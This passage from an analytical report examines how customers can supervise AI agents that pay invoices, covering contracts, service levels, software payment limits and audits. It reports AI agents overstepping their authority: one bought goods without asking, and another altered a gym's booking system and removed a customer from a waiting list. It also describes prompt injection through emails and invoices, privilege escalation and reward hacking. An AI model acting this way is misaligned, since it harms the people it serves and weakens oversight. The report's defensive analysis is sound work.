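The main reply to this argument is that outsourcing penalties never acted on the clerks directly. The customer cut the provider's fee, and the provider decided whether to train, discipline or replace its clerks. A provider that uses an AI agent is still a legal person with money and a reputation to lose, and it can retrain, restrict or replace the agent. Like AI agents, companies can't go to prison, but contracts have long influenced them through money and the people who run them.

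Kolt's three-part argument is mainly about the relationship between an AI agent and its user, and it leaves the relationship between the customer and the provider largely intact. Kolt's own proposals depend on companies responding to incentives. They would assign liability according to how well each company could prevent the harm and what resources it has to remedy it, partly to make companies more careful. Kolt also cites Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, who argue that producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to reputational damage.

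However, replacing the clerks can change how strongly a penalty affects the provider. Suppose the provider charges $50,000 a month and replaces clerks who cost $45,000 with an AI agent that costs $20,000. Its monthly profit rises from $5,000 to $30,000, so a $2,500 service credit takes a twelfth of its profit instead of half. Paying the credit may be cheaper than fixing the agent, but losing the contract would cost the provider six times as much profit as before. A customer in this position should ask for larger credits and make sure it can end the contract after repeated failures.

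The provider must also be able to turn that pressure into better work. A manager can tell clerks to be more careful with credit notes and leave them to work out how. With an AI agent, somebody has to find the pattern in its errors and then change the instructions, the model or the software limits around it. A penalty gives the provider a reason to do this but not the skill, so competence is again a problem, this time among the provider's engineers.

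If ten clerks share 10,000 invoices a month, one clerk's misunderstanding affects about 1,000 of them. A faulty instruction to an AI agent can affect all 10,000. Delay makes the problem worse, because a service credit calculated at the end of the month comes after the payments have gone out.

The reply therefore holds only if some company both loses money when the AI agent fails and can change how the agent behaves. A provider that runs the whole function comes closest to meeting both conditions. It loses fees, controls the agent's instructions and can put clerks back on the work, but it usually can't change the underlying model and has little power to bargain with the model developer. SCL's lawyers raise the possibility of a separate regime for AI subcontractors, in which the customer would have little control over their approval. A penalty could still push the provider to switch models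 or add checks, but the developer would not have to pay it.

The seller of a finished AI agent can change the product, but it typically promises so little that a month of poor performance for one customer costs it almost nothing. Its reputation gives it a stronger incentive to fix faults, since the same fault may affect many customers at once. An integrator has a lot to lose until the customer accepts the system and pays the last instalment. After that, the customer has no fee left to reduce unless the integrator has also signed a support contract.

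A customer that builds its own AI agent on a rented model bears most of the losses, so it has a strong incentive to prevent them even without an outsourcing clause. To do so, it depends on its own employees, whom it can still reward, question and dismiss. The view that controls depend on people is largely correct in this case, although those employees don't pay the invoices themselves.

The reply fails completely when an AI agent of unknown origin sends the customer a forged invoice, because the customer has nobody to penalise. Any control that stops the payment has to be in place before the invoice arrives.

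## The case for controlling AI agents through software limits

Some lawyers and engineers would build the supervision of AI agents around software limits. They reason that an AI agent is software, so the customer should rely on what it is technically able to do rather than on anyone's promise about it. For example, a bank's payment system can reject every payment above $10,000, regardless of who sent the invoice or whether the customer could sue anyone over it.

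Desai and Riedl (2026), a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, make this case in detail in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They agree with Kolt that penalties don't work on software. They treat the law of agency as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, rather than looking for a substitute penalty, and then ask which parts of computer science already do this. The harms include an agent that exceeds its authority, one that misjudges what a vague instruction allows, and one that secretly serves someone else. The law also protects outsiders, who need to know whom they are dealing with.

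They oppose treating the software itself as a legal agent, because companies could then use it to avoid responsibility. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

### How a programming interface stops a payment

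A language model produces only text. To pay an invoice, it needs an application programming interface (API), a fixed format that one program uses to send requests to another. As Desai and Riedl describe the process, the developer first lists the available tools in the model's hidden instructions. The model then writes a line of structured text that names a tool and gives details such as the supplier and the amount. Ordinary software reads that line and sends the request to the accounting system or the bank, which checks it and either carries it out or returns an error.

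The model can therefore only submit requests, which the bank's code approves or rejects. The code applies the same test whether a request is sensible, mistaken or planted by a fraudster.

Desai and Riedl illustrate this with an absent-minded historian who tells an AI agent to buy any book on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' pricing programs have pushed each other's prices up until the cheapest copy costs $24 million, as happened to a book about flies in 2011. The agent tries to buy it, but the card company declines the payment because the price exceeds the historian's credit limit.

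The example also shows how crude such a limit is. If the historian's credit limit had been $5,000, the card company would have approved a $4,000 copy of a book worth $40. Desai and Riedl point to purchase alerts and chargebacks as further protection, but those suit consumers better than manufacturers. Companies usually pay invoices by bank transfer, which is much harder to reverse.

### Four limits on the invoice AI agent

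The invoice customer could turn much of its delegation of authority into settings in its own accounting system and at its bank. The figures are again invented.

| Limit | What the software does | Contract term it replaces, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | The AI agent signs in under its own account, never a clerk's, and both systems log its actions under that name | The provider's promise to keep records for an auditor |
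| Least privilege (only the access the task needs) | The account can read orders and delivery records and prepare payments. It cannot add a supplier or change bank details | The "must refuse" part of the delegation of authority |
| Payment limit | The bank rejects any payment above $10,000 that lacks a second approval, and stops the account once it has paid out $600,000 in a day | The spending limit in the scope clause, and some of the need for a liability claim |
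| Second approval | The bank holds a larger payment until the finance manager releases it from a different account | The promise to stop and ask |

The daily limit is necessary because a limit on each payment does not restrict how many payments the AI agent makes. If the average invoice is $1,000, the manufacturer pays out about $455,000 on a normal working day, so a daily limit of $600,000 leaves some room. Without that limit, a faulty AI agent could send 1,000 payments of $9,000 in one morning and lose the customer $9 million. One bad day could still cost $600,000, which equals the contract's entire liability cap.

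The bank's second-approval requirement also improves on the contract because it holds an oversized payment even if the AI agent misreads the rule. The written delegation works only if the agent recognises that an invoice is too large and chooses to hold it.

These limits don't prevent the AI agent from paying invoices late, and they don't compensate the customer for a loss. The customer also has to control the limits. If the provider can raise the $10,000 limit itself, the customer is again relying on the provider's promise not to do so. A customer can keep that control if the provider works inside the customer's accounting system, as the invoice provider does, but usually can't if it sends its invoices away and receives a monthly report.

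### Training for loyalty, and explanations

API limits don't deal with divided loyalty. Desai and Riedl imagine an AI agent that a user tells to buy a record player for under $450. The agent pays $350 for a model that another shop sells for $300, because the company behind the agent earns a commission from the more expensive shop. No spending limit would catch that. The invoice provider has a similar conflict, since it earns $5 an invoice and would collect $20 if its agent encouraged a supplier to split one bill into four.

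Developers already train models to give answers that people, or other models, rate as helpful, honest and harmless. As a remedy, Desai and Riedl would also train AI agents to be loyal to the user and to disclose that they are acting for someone. The two point out that OpenAI's published rules of February 2025 rank the deploying company's instructions above the user's. In their view, an AI agent trained to follow that ranking would legally represent the deploying company, which for the invoice customer is the provider.

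Loyalty training would be worth having, but it is a weaker control than a bank's limit because the customer can't inspect it and the model may not follow it. Desai and Riedl report that OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent that was supposed to ask before any significant action, bought a journalist a dozen eggs for $31.43 without asking. The journalist learned of it from a notification from the credit card company.

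They also want AI agents to explain their actions both beforehand and afterwards. An AI agent told to get an urgent document to another city by 9 a.m. might choose a $150 courier over a $75 one. If it said before booking that it had chosen speed because the user gave no price limit, the user could set one. An explanation afterwards helps the user decide whether to contest or reverse the action.

The invoice AI agent could likewise tell the finance manager that it was about to pay bill 1041-A because the number differed from 1041. The manager would spot the mistake at once. But nobody can read 10,000 such notes a month, so advance explanations are practical mainly for payments the system already holds. Desai and Riedl also warn that a model's stated reasons may not match how it reached its decision, and that a poor explanation can lead people to trust the system more than they should.

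### What governments advise

Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives some of the most specific official advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It recommends giving an AI agent only the tools and data its task requires, and its own identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising AI agent. Companies should record each delegation of authority, and nobody should give an AI agent more authority than they have themselves. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions for which a company might require a person's approval. It also describes requiring approval only for payments above a set amount, which is how the $10,000 limit works.

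IMDA updated the framework in May 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version lists access controls, human approvals and logging among the core components of an AI agent, and distinguishes structural and rule-based controls from those that depend on the model or its prompt. The bank's $10,000 limit is a rule-based control, and the customer should not confuse it with a prompt control, such as the sentence "never pay more than $10,000" in the AI agent's instructions.

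The United States is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outline a possible National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) project that would show companies how to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. One such standard is the OAuth protocol, which lets one program act for a user in another. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since released a summary of them but still invites comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). The initial work excludes AI agents from untrusted outside sources, so it won't help the customer identify whoever sent a forged invoice.

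The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is more cautious. It is joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, including CISA (2026) in the United States. In one of its examples, an attacker hides instructions in a phishing email so that an AI agent monitoring the inbox downloads malware. An invoice also comes from an outsider and could carry a hidden instruction to pay a different account. The agencies call for strict control of privileges, and the Australian Signals Directorate summarises their advice as deploying in stages and keeping to low-risk tasks. A manufacturer following this advice might start its agent on small invoices from suppliers it has paid for years.

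### The AI agent as an insider

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reaches similar conclusions by comparing AI agents with staff. The Executive Brief's *Satya Nadella says AI agents need identities, permissions, and audits like employees* reports a podcast interview in which he also called for sandboxes, closed environments that limit what software can affect, and for companies to set auditable policies for AI agents. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) treats AI agents as possible insider threats. It warns that some AI agents in a workplace may become "double agents" and that companies need proper controls to protect themselves.

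Microsoft sells software for managing identities and permissions, so it gains if companies take this advice. The comparison is still good, because controls on insiders never depended much on motive. Finance departments have long had one person enter a payment and another release it. That rule works equally well against a thief, a tired clerk and a clerk fooled by a forged email, so Kolt's objection to bonuses and fines barely applies to it.

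The rule requires the second person to be independent of the first. If the customer replaced the finance manager with another AI agent built on the same model, the same forgery might fool both agents.

### Where software limits fall short

Someone has to write the limits in advance. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can apply least privilege (giving an AI agent only the access it needs) when it can't fully predict what the agent will need to do, and they leave the question open. IMDA acknowledges that most authorisation systems use fixed permissions, while AI agents may need permissions that change with the task and its risk. Existing systems are also designed for one identifiable user, so they work poorly for an AI agent that serves several people with different permissions, or that creates other AI agents to help it.

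A list of permissions is as incomplete as any contract, but a well-designed permission system blocks any action the list doesn't cover, and somebody has to ask for access. When a contract doesn't cover an action, the parties argue afterwards about whether the AI agent was allowed to take it. For payments, wrongly blocking one is usually better than wrongly allowing one, though it can make a supplier wait for its money.

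A more serious weakness is that an action can be within every limit and still be wrong. The $8,000 payment for cracked pumps goes to an approved supplier, at the account on file, for less than $10,000, so the bank would let it through. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user got the booking they had asked for, but the gym's software had evidently permitted changes that the gym's rules did not allow. Tighter permissions might have protected the waiting list, but no permission setting can detect that pumps arrived cracked unless someone connects it to the warehouse's records.

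API limits are also weaker when an AI agent can operate a whole computer. Desai and Riedl concede that OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own machine, can execute any command the user could type, so it can bypass barriers that rely on the agent not knowing about other tools. The invoice customer should therefore connect its AI agent to a narrow payment interface rather than give it a browser already signed in to the bank.

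Software limits can also fail. CISA lists privilege escalation, in which a user or program gains more access than intended, among the risks of AI agents. The invoice customer is safer with limits in two separate systems, because an AI agent that gained extra rights in the accounting software would still be bound by the bank's $10,000 limit.

Defenders of software limits can reply that human contractors exceed their access too. A clerk can borrow a colleague's password or copy a list of bank details, and no contract physically prevents it. Desai and Riedl compare how far a principal can require an agent to pass on information, and they say software has "little room to disobey" while people have "great room to disobey". Companies still hire contractors and manage the risk by narrowing their access and watching for misuse.

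A limit doesn't have to be perfect to be better than a promise, but deterrence greatly helps the limits placed on people. A contractor who breaks into a bank's system may go to prison, so very few try, and the barrier seldom has to withstand a determined attempt from inside. The threat of prison doesn't deter an AI agent, which can retry a blocked action thousands of times in a day, and many copies of it can try at once.

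The customer can compensate for some of this by treating refusals as a warning. IMDA suggests alerts for attempted unauthorised access and for repeated failures to use a tool. A clerk who is refused twice will probably ask a colleague what is wrong, but an AI agent may keep trying. If the bank refuses the agent forty times in an hour, the bank should suspend the account automatically and leave the finance manager to find out why.

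## Whether an AI agent's work can be held to a service level

Software limits can block a payment, but they don't get the right invoices paid on time. Outsourcing contracts use service levels for that. A service level works for an AI agent only if the parties can count the agent's mistakes and the count reflects what the customer cares about.

### The five parts of a service level

A service level needs a metric, a measurement period, a data source, exclusions and a service credit.

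The metric is usually a fraction, and the contract has to define both the numerator and the denominator. For the invoice provider, the numerator might be the number of invoices paid to the right supplier, in the right amount and by the due date. The denominator could be all 10,000 invoices or only those the AI agent handled alone. Under the delegation of authority described earlier, the finance manager's team reviews about 700 invoices a month. If the denominator excludes those, the provider can raise its score by having the AI agent hold more of the difficult invoices for review.

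Measuring accuracy by the month is convenient because the provider bills monthly, but it can hide a bad day. The AI agent handles about 455 invoices on a normal working day. It could get 90 of them wrong in one day, about a fifth, and still meet a 99 percent monthly target if it made no more than ten errors in the rest of the month. A daily alert would catch that, and the credit could still be calculated monthly.

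The data source affects the score because the provider's own records may count a double payment as two successes. The customer's ledger, bank statements and complaints from suppliers reveal more errors, but later. A supplier that receives the same $4,000 twice may not mention it for months, so the contract should let the parties correct an earlier month's score. The customer also needs audit rights that give it access to the logs behind the metric.

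Exclusions stop failures that the provider could not prevent, such as a bank outage, from counting against the service level. Faegre Drinker suggests that a contract may also set lower service levels for periods when the AI tools are unavailable for reasons outside either party's control. The invoice customer should keep that allowance narrow, because the provider chose the model and could hold a second model or a few clerks in reserve.

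The service credit in the earlier example was 5 percent of the fee. Even a 10 percent credit would return only $5,000, less than one $9,000 payment to the wrong supplier, and it would stay the same however much the customer lost. Whether the customer can recover more depends on the liability clauses. A single fixed credit also gives the provider no reason to limit the damage once it has missed the target, since it owes the same credit for 101 errors as for 600. The parties could instead agree on a credit that grows with every additional 50 errors, up to a maximum.

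### From uptime to results

Mayer Brown prefers targets for results to targets for uptime. It gives three examples: 99 percent of invoices processed correctly against the purchase order, 99 percent of support tickets handled within the required time, and complaints about fewer than 1 percent of the AI agent's autonomous actions. The firm suggests asking the people who run the process what good work looks like and turning their answers into numbers.

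Any one of these numbers can look good while the service is poor, so a customer needs several.

| Metric | In the invoice contract | How the score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of invoices paid correctly | The AI agent hands every difficult invoice to a person |
| Timeliness | Share paid by the due date | It pays doubtful invoices to avoid being late |
| Handoff rate | Share sent to the finance manager | It approves invoices that it should have held |
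| Rework rate | Share that somebody has to correct afterwards | Nobody looks for the errors |

In its paper on integrators, Mayer Brown separates four kinds of performance commitment. Implementation commitments cover building the system, including milestones, documentation and training. Operational commitments cover running it, including uptime, support and response to incidents. Agent-performance commitments cover the AI agent's own work, with measures such as completion, handoff and rework rates. Business-outcome commitments cover the results the customer wants, such as lower costs or faster payment.

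The last kind is the most valuable to the customer and the hardest to write. Suppose the manufacturer wants to pay invoices five days after receiving them instead of twelve. The AI agent may need only a minute, but the warehouse may take a week to record deliveries. Mayer Brown therefore wants such contracts to define the baseline, what would justify resetting it, the data sources and what the customer must do. The firm also warns that if a contract defines success only for the AI agent, the customer may get a working agent but no business value.

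Faegre Drinker suggests comparing the customer's spending with historical figures and sharing the savings where accuracy or error rates are hard to calculate. The firm accepts that this shows whether the AI agent saves money, but not whether its work is accurate.

### What 99 percent allows

An AI agent with a true error rate of exactly 1 percent will average 100 errors a month, the most the target allows. If the errors are independent, the monthly count will typically vary from that average by about 10 (the standard deviation is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99). The provider would then exceed 100 errors, and owe a credit, in nearly half of all months by chance alone. To miss the target only rarely, the provider needs an AI agent that averages about 80 errors a month.

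An AI agent's errors are often not independent. If suppliers who send 5 percent of the invoices adopt a new layout and the agent misreads it, the customer gets 500 errors at once. Independent errors at a rate of 1 percent would almost never produce that many in a month. The customer should therefore ask for accuracy by supplier, invoice format and currency as well as overall. The agent could get every invoice wrong in a category of 40 a month and lower overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

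A high target is harder to reach on long tasks. If a task takes twenty steps and the AI agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it completes the task correctly about 82 percent of the time (0.99 to the twentieth power). To complete 99 percent of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.95 percent of steps right. Checks along the way help because the agent can notice and correct a mistake at step six before it affects later steps.

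### Testing before acceptance

Customers traditionally accept software after it passes an agreed set of tests. Mayer Brown argues that one successful test does not show how an AI agent will perform in production, because its responses vary. The firm suggests running the agent on an agreed evaluation set, with thresholds for accuracy and speed, and then testing business outcomes over time in the customer's real operations.

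The size of that set depends on what the customer wants to prove. If the AI agent processes 299 randomly chosen invoices without an error, the customer can be 95 percent confident that its accuracy is at least 99 percent, because an agent with a true accuracy of 99 percent would have just under a 5 percent chance of processing them all correctly. Processing 20 invoices without an error proves very little, because an agent that was right only 90 percent of the time would do that about one time in eight.

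An AI agent with a true accuracy of 99.5 percent, comfortably above the target, would pass the strict test only about 22 percent of the time. The parties could instead allow one error in 473 invoices, which gives the customer the same confidence and raises that agent's chance of passing to about 32 percent. A larger sample would be fairer still, and invoices are easy to test because the customer already knows how it paid last year's.

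All these figures depend on the test invoices resembling future ones. A test on last year's invoices doesn't cover layouts that first appear next year, so it supports a promise only about familiar work. The customer could add difficult cases, such as credit notes, duplicate bills and forged letterheads, and score them separately.

### How consistent AI agents are

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) report the fullest measurements of reliability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, running each task five times. The benchmarks were GAIA, which consists of research tasks using web pages and files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service work such as refunds and booking changes.

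Their measure of consistency takes each task's success rate, doubles it, subtracts one and squares the result. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, but only 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. The score is separate from accuracy because a customer can send all credit notes to a person if an AI agent always fails on them, but can't plan around failures that happen at random.

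Consistency was low for all 15 models. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled tool timeouts and errors well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. The invoice customer therefore has reason to treat a reworded prompt as a change that needs testing.

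The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. The most capable recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and this trend supports holding agents to service levels. But the customer service results come from only 26 tasks, and the newest models in the study date from mid-2026.

Clearer instructions may help with part of the problem. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) found that the reliability of AI agents that operate a computer depended on how people specified the task and on how the agents' behaviour varied between runs. They recommend letting AI agents ask about ambiguous tasks. The invoice contract already does this by requiring the AI agent to hold any invoice that no rule covers.

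METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of AI progress. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. This measure is less useful for judging service levels than it seems, because no customer would accept an invoice provider that succeeded half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

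METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons for 80 percent success but not for 99 percent, because measuring 99 percent horizons would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. It counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Paying 10,000 invoices is likewise a short task done 10,000 times, so the customer can't tell from a long horizon how many payments will go wrong.

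METR reported that on tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, an AI agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but the pattern supports measuring each category of work separately in a contract, because an average success rate of 50 percent describes only the tasks with mixed results.

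Figures from real work vary just as widely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, measured AI agents inside the company. They completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80 percent success, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times longer than Google's. The ratios are rough because Naam converts a general capability score into task lengths, but the direction fits METR's finding that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

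Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. In their first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the Princeton study, so the two sources aren't fully independent. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result from METR, where AI models designed evaluations for staff, who judged none of them useful.

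Paying invoices is mostly easy for an AI agent to learn and for a customer to measure, because a computer can compare an invoice with an order. Negotiating a disputed bill is harder to learn and to measure, since a supplier may accept a deal this month and quietly raise its prices the next. A customer can therefore set a demanding target for payments but should be wary of setting one for negotiations.

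### When the target displaces the work

Even a well-measured target can make a service worse. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If effort spent on one task leaves less for another, a strong reward for the measurable task draws effort away from the rest. Their example is teachers who are paid according to test scores and neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover. The employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, even when it has a good measure of one task.

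Outsourcing customers call a service report a "watermelon" when it is green on the outside and red inside, meaning that the provider has met every target but the users are unhappy. For example, a help desk that must close tickets within four hours can meet the target by closing them unsolved and letting the callers open new ones.

The invoice provider divides its engineers' time in the same way. If its credits depend only on accuracy and timeliness, it has little reason to improve how the AI agent answers suppliers' questions or spots unusual bills. Holmström and Milgrom's argument still applies when an AI agent replaces the clerks, because the engineers respond to money even though the agent does not.

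An AI agent may also learn to produce the measured result without doing the task, even if it has no motive to cheat, because developers train models by rewarding measured success. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for it in its test runs, then has several people review the suspicious runs before it publishes a score. A customer that relies on an automatic score needs similar checks.

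The clerks also did work that no metric captured. Paying the $8,000 bill for cracked pumps counts as a success when measured "against the purchase order", and holding it past the due date could count as a failure. A clerk might have held it anyway and accepted the lower score. The customer can add a rule for damaged goods, but it will find the next gap only if somebody checks a sample of the payments scored as correct.

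### A provider that can switch models

So far, the provider has been honest about which model does the work, but it could switch to a cheaper one without telling the customer, a problem economists call moral hazard. The customer would see only a few more errors and might blame bad luck.

Suppose a good model costs the provider 20 cents an invoice and is right 99 percent of the time, while a cheap one costs 5 cents and is right 97 percent of the time. The customer pays $5 for each correct payment and nothing for the rest. After model costs, the provider earns an average of $4.75 an invoice with the good model and $4.80 with the cheap one. At 10,000 invoices a month, switching to the cheap model adds $500 to the provider's monthly profit and 200 errors to the customer's ledger. Payment by result therefore doesn't guarantee good results, because losing $5 per error is too small a penalty to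 make the better model more profitable.

In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) let customers leave whenever they like, a complication that most contract theory leaves out. In their model, the provider secretly chooses between a better, costlier model and a worse, cheaper one. Each task passes or fails, and the customer may stop after any task for reasons the provider can't predict. They look for a payment rule that makes the better model worthwhile for the provider however the customer decides to stop.

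Paying for each success can lead a provider to use a worse model. If the customer leaves after the first success, as someone with a single problem to solve might, the provider receives one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the one with the lower cost per success. Velasevic and colleagues take figures from a public leaderboard of coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.1 had a success rate of 61 percent and a cost of 27.03, against 50 percent and 8.05 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Dividing cost by success rate gives about 44 for Opus 4.1 and 16 for 3.7 Sonnet, so the provider would use 3.7 Sonnet despite its lower success rate.

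Under the other rule, the customer pays a large sum only if every task succeeds. This is the cheapest way to encourage good work in a contract of fixed length. But a customer that leaves after the first failure pays nothing, so the provider again has no reason to pay for the better model.

Their solution compares how likely the whole record of passes and failures is under the promised model and under the cheap one. The customer pays an agreed sum if the record is at least as likely under the promised model, and otherwise pays nothing. A running score starts at 1 and is multiplied, for each result, by that result's likelihood under the cheap model divided by its likelihood under the promised one. With the invented invoice figures, each correct payment lowers the score by about 2 percent (0.97/0.99), and each error triples it (0.03/0.01). The provider is paid if the score is 1 or lower when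 the customer stops.

Over a month of 10,000 invoices, the provider would qualify with up to 182 errors. An honest provider averaging 100 errors would almost never fail that test, and one using the cheap model, with about 300, would almost never pass. An ordinary 99 percent target allows only 100 errors, so it would penalise the honest provider in nearly half of all months. The 182-error limit is for detecting a switch of models, and it doesn't compensate a customer that expected no more than 100 errors.

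The maximum payment has to cover the extra cost of honest service under the least favourable way of stopping. It grows when the better model costs more or when the two models' records are harder to tell apart. Velasevic and colleagues prove that no rule meeting their conditions can work with a smaller one.

Under the strict version, a provider using the promised model gets nothing if it makes one error among the first 54 invoices and the customer leaves at that moment. Raising the threshold from 1 to 20 guarantees that an honest provider goes unpaid at most 5 percent of the time, no matter when the customer leaves, but the customer must offer a larger sum.

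In practice, the customer rarely knows how accurate the cheap model would be. A variant of the rule needs only the promised service level and a "stake" that determines how sharply each result moves the score. This is close to an SLA, except that the customer can check the score at any moment without raising the risk that an honest provider fails through bad luck. That protection applies only while the provider meets the level at every point, not merely on average, so it no longer covers an AI agent that suddenly misreads 5 percent of invoices.

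A cumulative score also gives a provider credit for past work. If the invoice provider used the good model for a month and then switched, its score would take about 7,000 more invoices, or three weeks, to climb back to 1. Restarting the score each month would limit that advantage.

Velasevic and colleagues tested the rule on simulated data and leaderboard results, not on signed contracts. They assume the customer has the bargaining power to demand payment by performance, which few buyers of off-the-shelf AI agents have. The rule also depends on a correct verdict for each invoice, and better mathematics won't help if the provider supplies those verdicts.

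### Who decides that a case is resolved

Sellers of customer service software have gone furthest in charging for results. When Intercom launched its AI agent Fin in 2023, it charged 99 cents for each resolution. It counted a conversation as resolved if the person confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more. Salesforce launched a rival, Agentforce, in 2024 at $2 a conversation, so businesses paid whether or not the agent solved the problem.

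Intercom's approach puts more of the seller's income at risk, but a customer's silence is weak evidence that the problem was solved. A supplier that asks the manufacturer's AI agent about a missing $300 may get a polite, wrong answer and give up. The seller still collects its 99 cents, and the manufacturer may later lose a supplier. If the supplier phones the next day instead of giving up, the software may not connect the call with the conversation it has already counted as a success.

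The customer could ask for a waiting period of, say, seven days, and pay nothing if the same person returns with the same question through any channel in that time. It could also review 100 supposedly resolved cases a month and reduce the whole bill by the share it finds unresolved. If 12 of the 100 were unresolved, a bill for 5,000 resolutions would fall from $4,950 to $4,356. The seller would reasonably want a say in choosing the reviewer, because the customer, like the seller, has a financial interest in the result.

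Under a price per resolution, a seller whose AI agent resolves only 30 percent of cases earns less but does not breach the contract, because the pricing does not commit the seller to any level of quality. Off-the-shelf contracts usually promise only availability, so a customer that needs 80 percent of cases resolved has to negotiate that service level separately.

### When behaviour changes after signing

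An acceptance test shows how the AI agent performed on the day of the test. A new model version, a reworded prompt or a change in the suppliers' invoices can make that result outdated. Morgan Lewis describes contracts that require the provider to monitor for such drift and to pause or retrain a model whose outputs have gone wrong, even if the system is technically available. Some also set a "retraining window", a fixed time in which the provider must correct a material problem.

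The invoice customer can check for drift by keeping 1,000 old invoices with known answers and running them through every new version of the agent. It should compare the individual results as well as the totals. If the old version got ten wrong and the new one gets a different ten wrong, accuracy is still 99 percent, but the finance manager's team has learned to look for the old mistakes.

If a customer tests with the same 1,000 invoices each time, the provider may tune its AI agent to them. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for a reliability score without fixing the underlying faults can create a false sense of security. They recommend benchmarks that can generate new variations instead of using a fixed set of questions. The customer could replace a quarter of its test invoices each month and not share the answers with the provider.

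The service level may also need to change as models improve, since they can improve faster than clerks usually did. A target that is hard for an AI agent to meet in January may be easy by December, and if the target stays the same, the provider keeps the benefit of every improvement. The parties could review the target every six months, using the test results, and agree in advance how much of any gain goes into a higher target and how much into a lower fee.

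### Measurements that would decide between the views

A customer could test the competing views of supervision by reviewing a year of its own payment errors. For each one, it would record the amount, the supplier, the model version, whether the written delegation covered the case, and whether a software limit could have stopped the payment. It would also run the invoice through the agent five more times.

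Rerunning the invoices would separate systematic faults from chance. If most of the rerun invoices fail every time, the provider can find the pattern and correct it, and a service credit gives it a reason to do so. If most fail only once in five attempts, the provider may have nothing specific to fix, and the customer would gain more from a second check on each payment than from a credit.

If Mayer Brown's approach works, errors should fall after the provider pays a credit, and fall further where the credit is larger. A single contract can't show this, because newer models would probably reduce errors anyway. A customer with several providers could set a different credit for each and compare how much their errors fall over the same months.

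The other records help the customer assess the objections. If the costliest errors resemble the cracked pumps, which met every written condition, Kolt and the Hadfields are right that the contract had relied on the clerks' judgment, and a higher accuracy target won't restore that judgment. If most of the money was instead lost to duplicate payments and changed bank accounts, ordinary code could have blocked those payments, and the customer should pay for software limits before it negotiates a larger credit.

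## What an audit of an AI agent can establish

A customer needs the provider's records to sort a year of payment errors by cause, because its own ledger shows only the results. The right to audit gives it access to those records and to the provider's systems, staff and premises.

When clerks paid the invoices, an auditor might have picked 60 payments and traced each to its order, delivery record and bank entry. The auditor would then have watched the clerks to see whether they followed the written procedure, and checked that former employees could no longer log in. The provider would have received a list of findings with a date for fixing each one.

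Audits take both sides time, so providers usually negotiate limits, such as thirty days' notice and one audit a year unless something has gone wrong. Several customers of the same provider can share the cost by appointing one auditor, an arrangement called a pooled audit. Many customers never visit and instead rely on a report the provider has commissioned.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

The best-known report of this kind is SOC 2, which follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An independent accounting firm examines the provider's controls, always for security and, if the provider chooses, for availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity (whether its systems process data completely, accurately and on time). A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period,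 often six to twelve months. A related report, SOC 1, covers controls that affect customers' financial statements.

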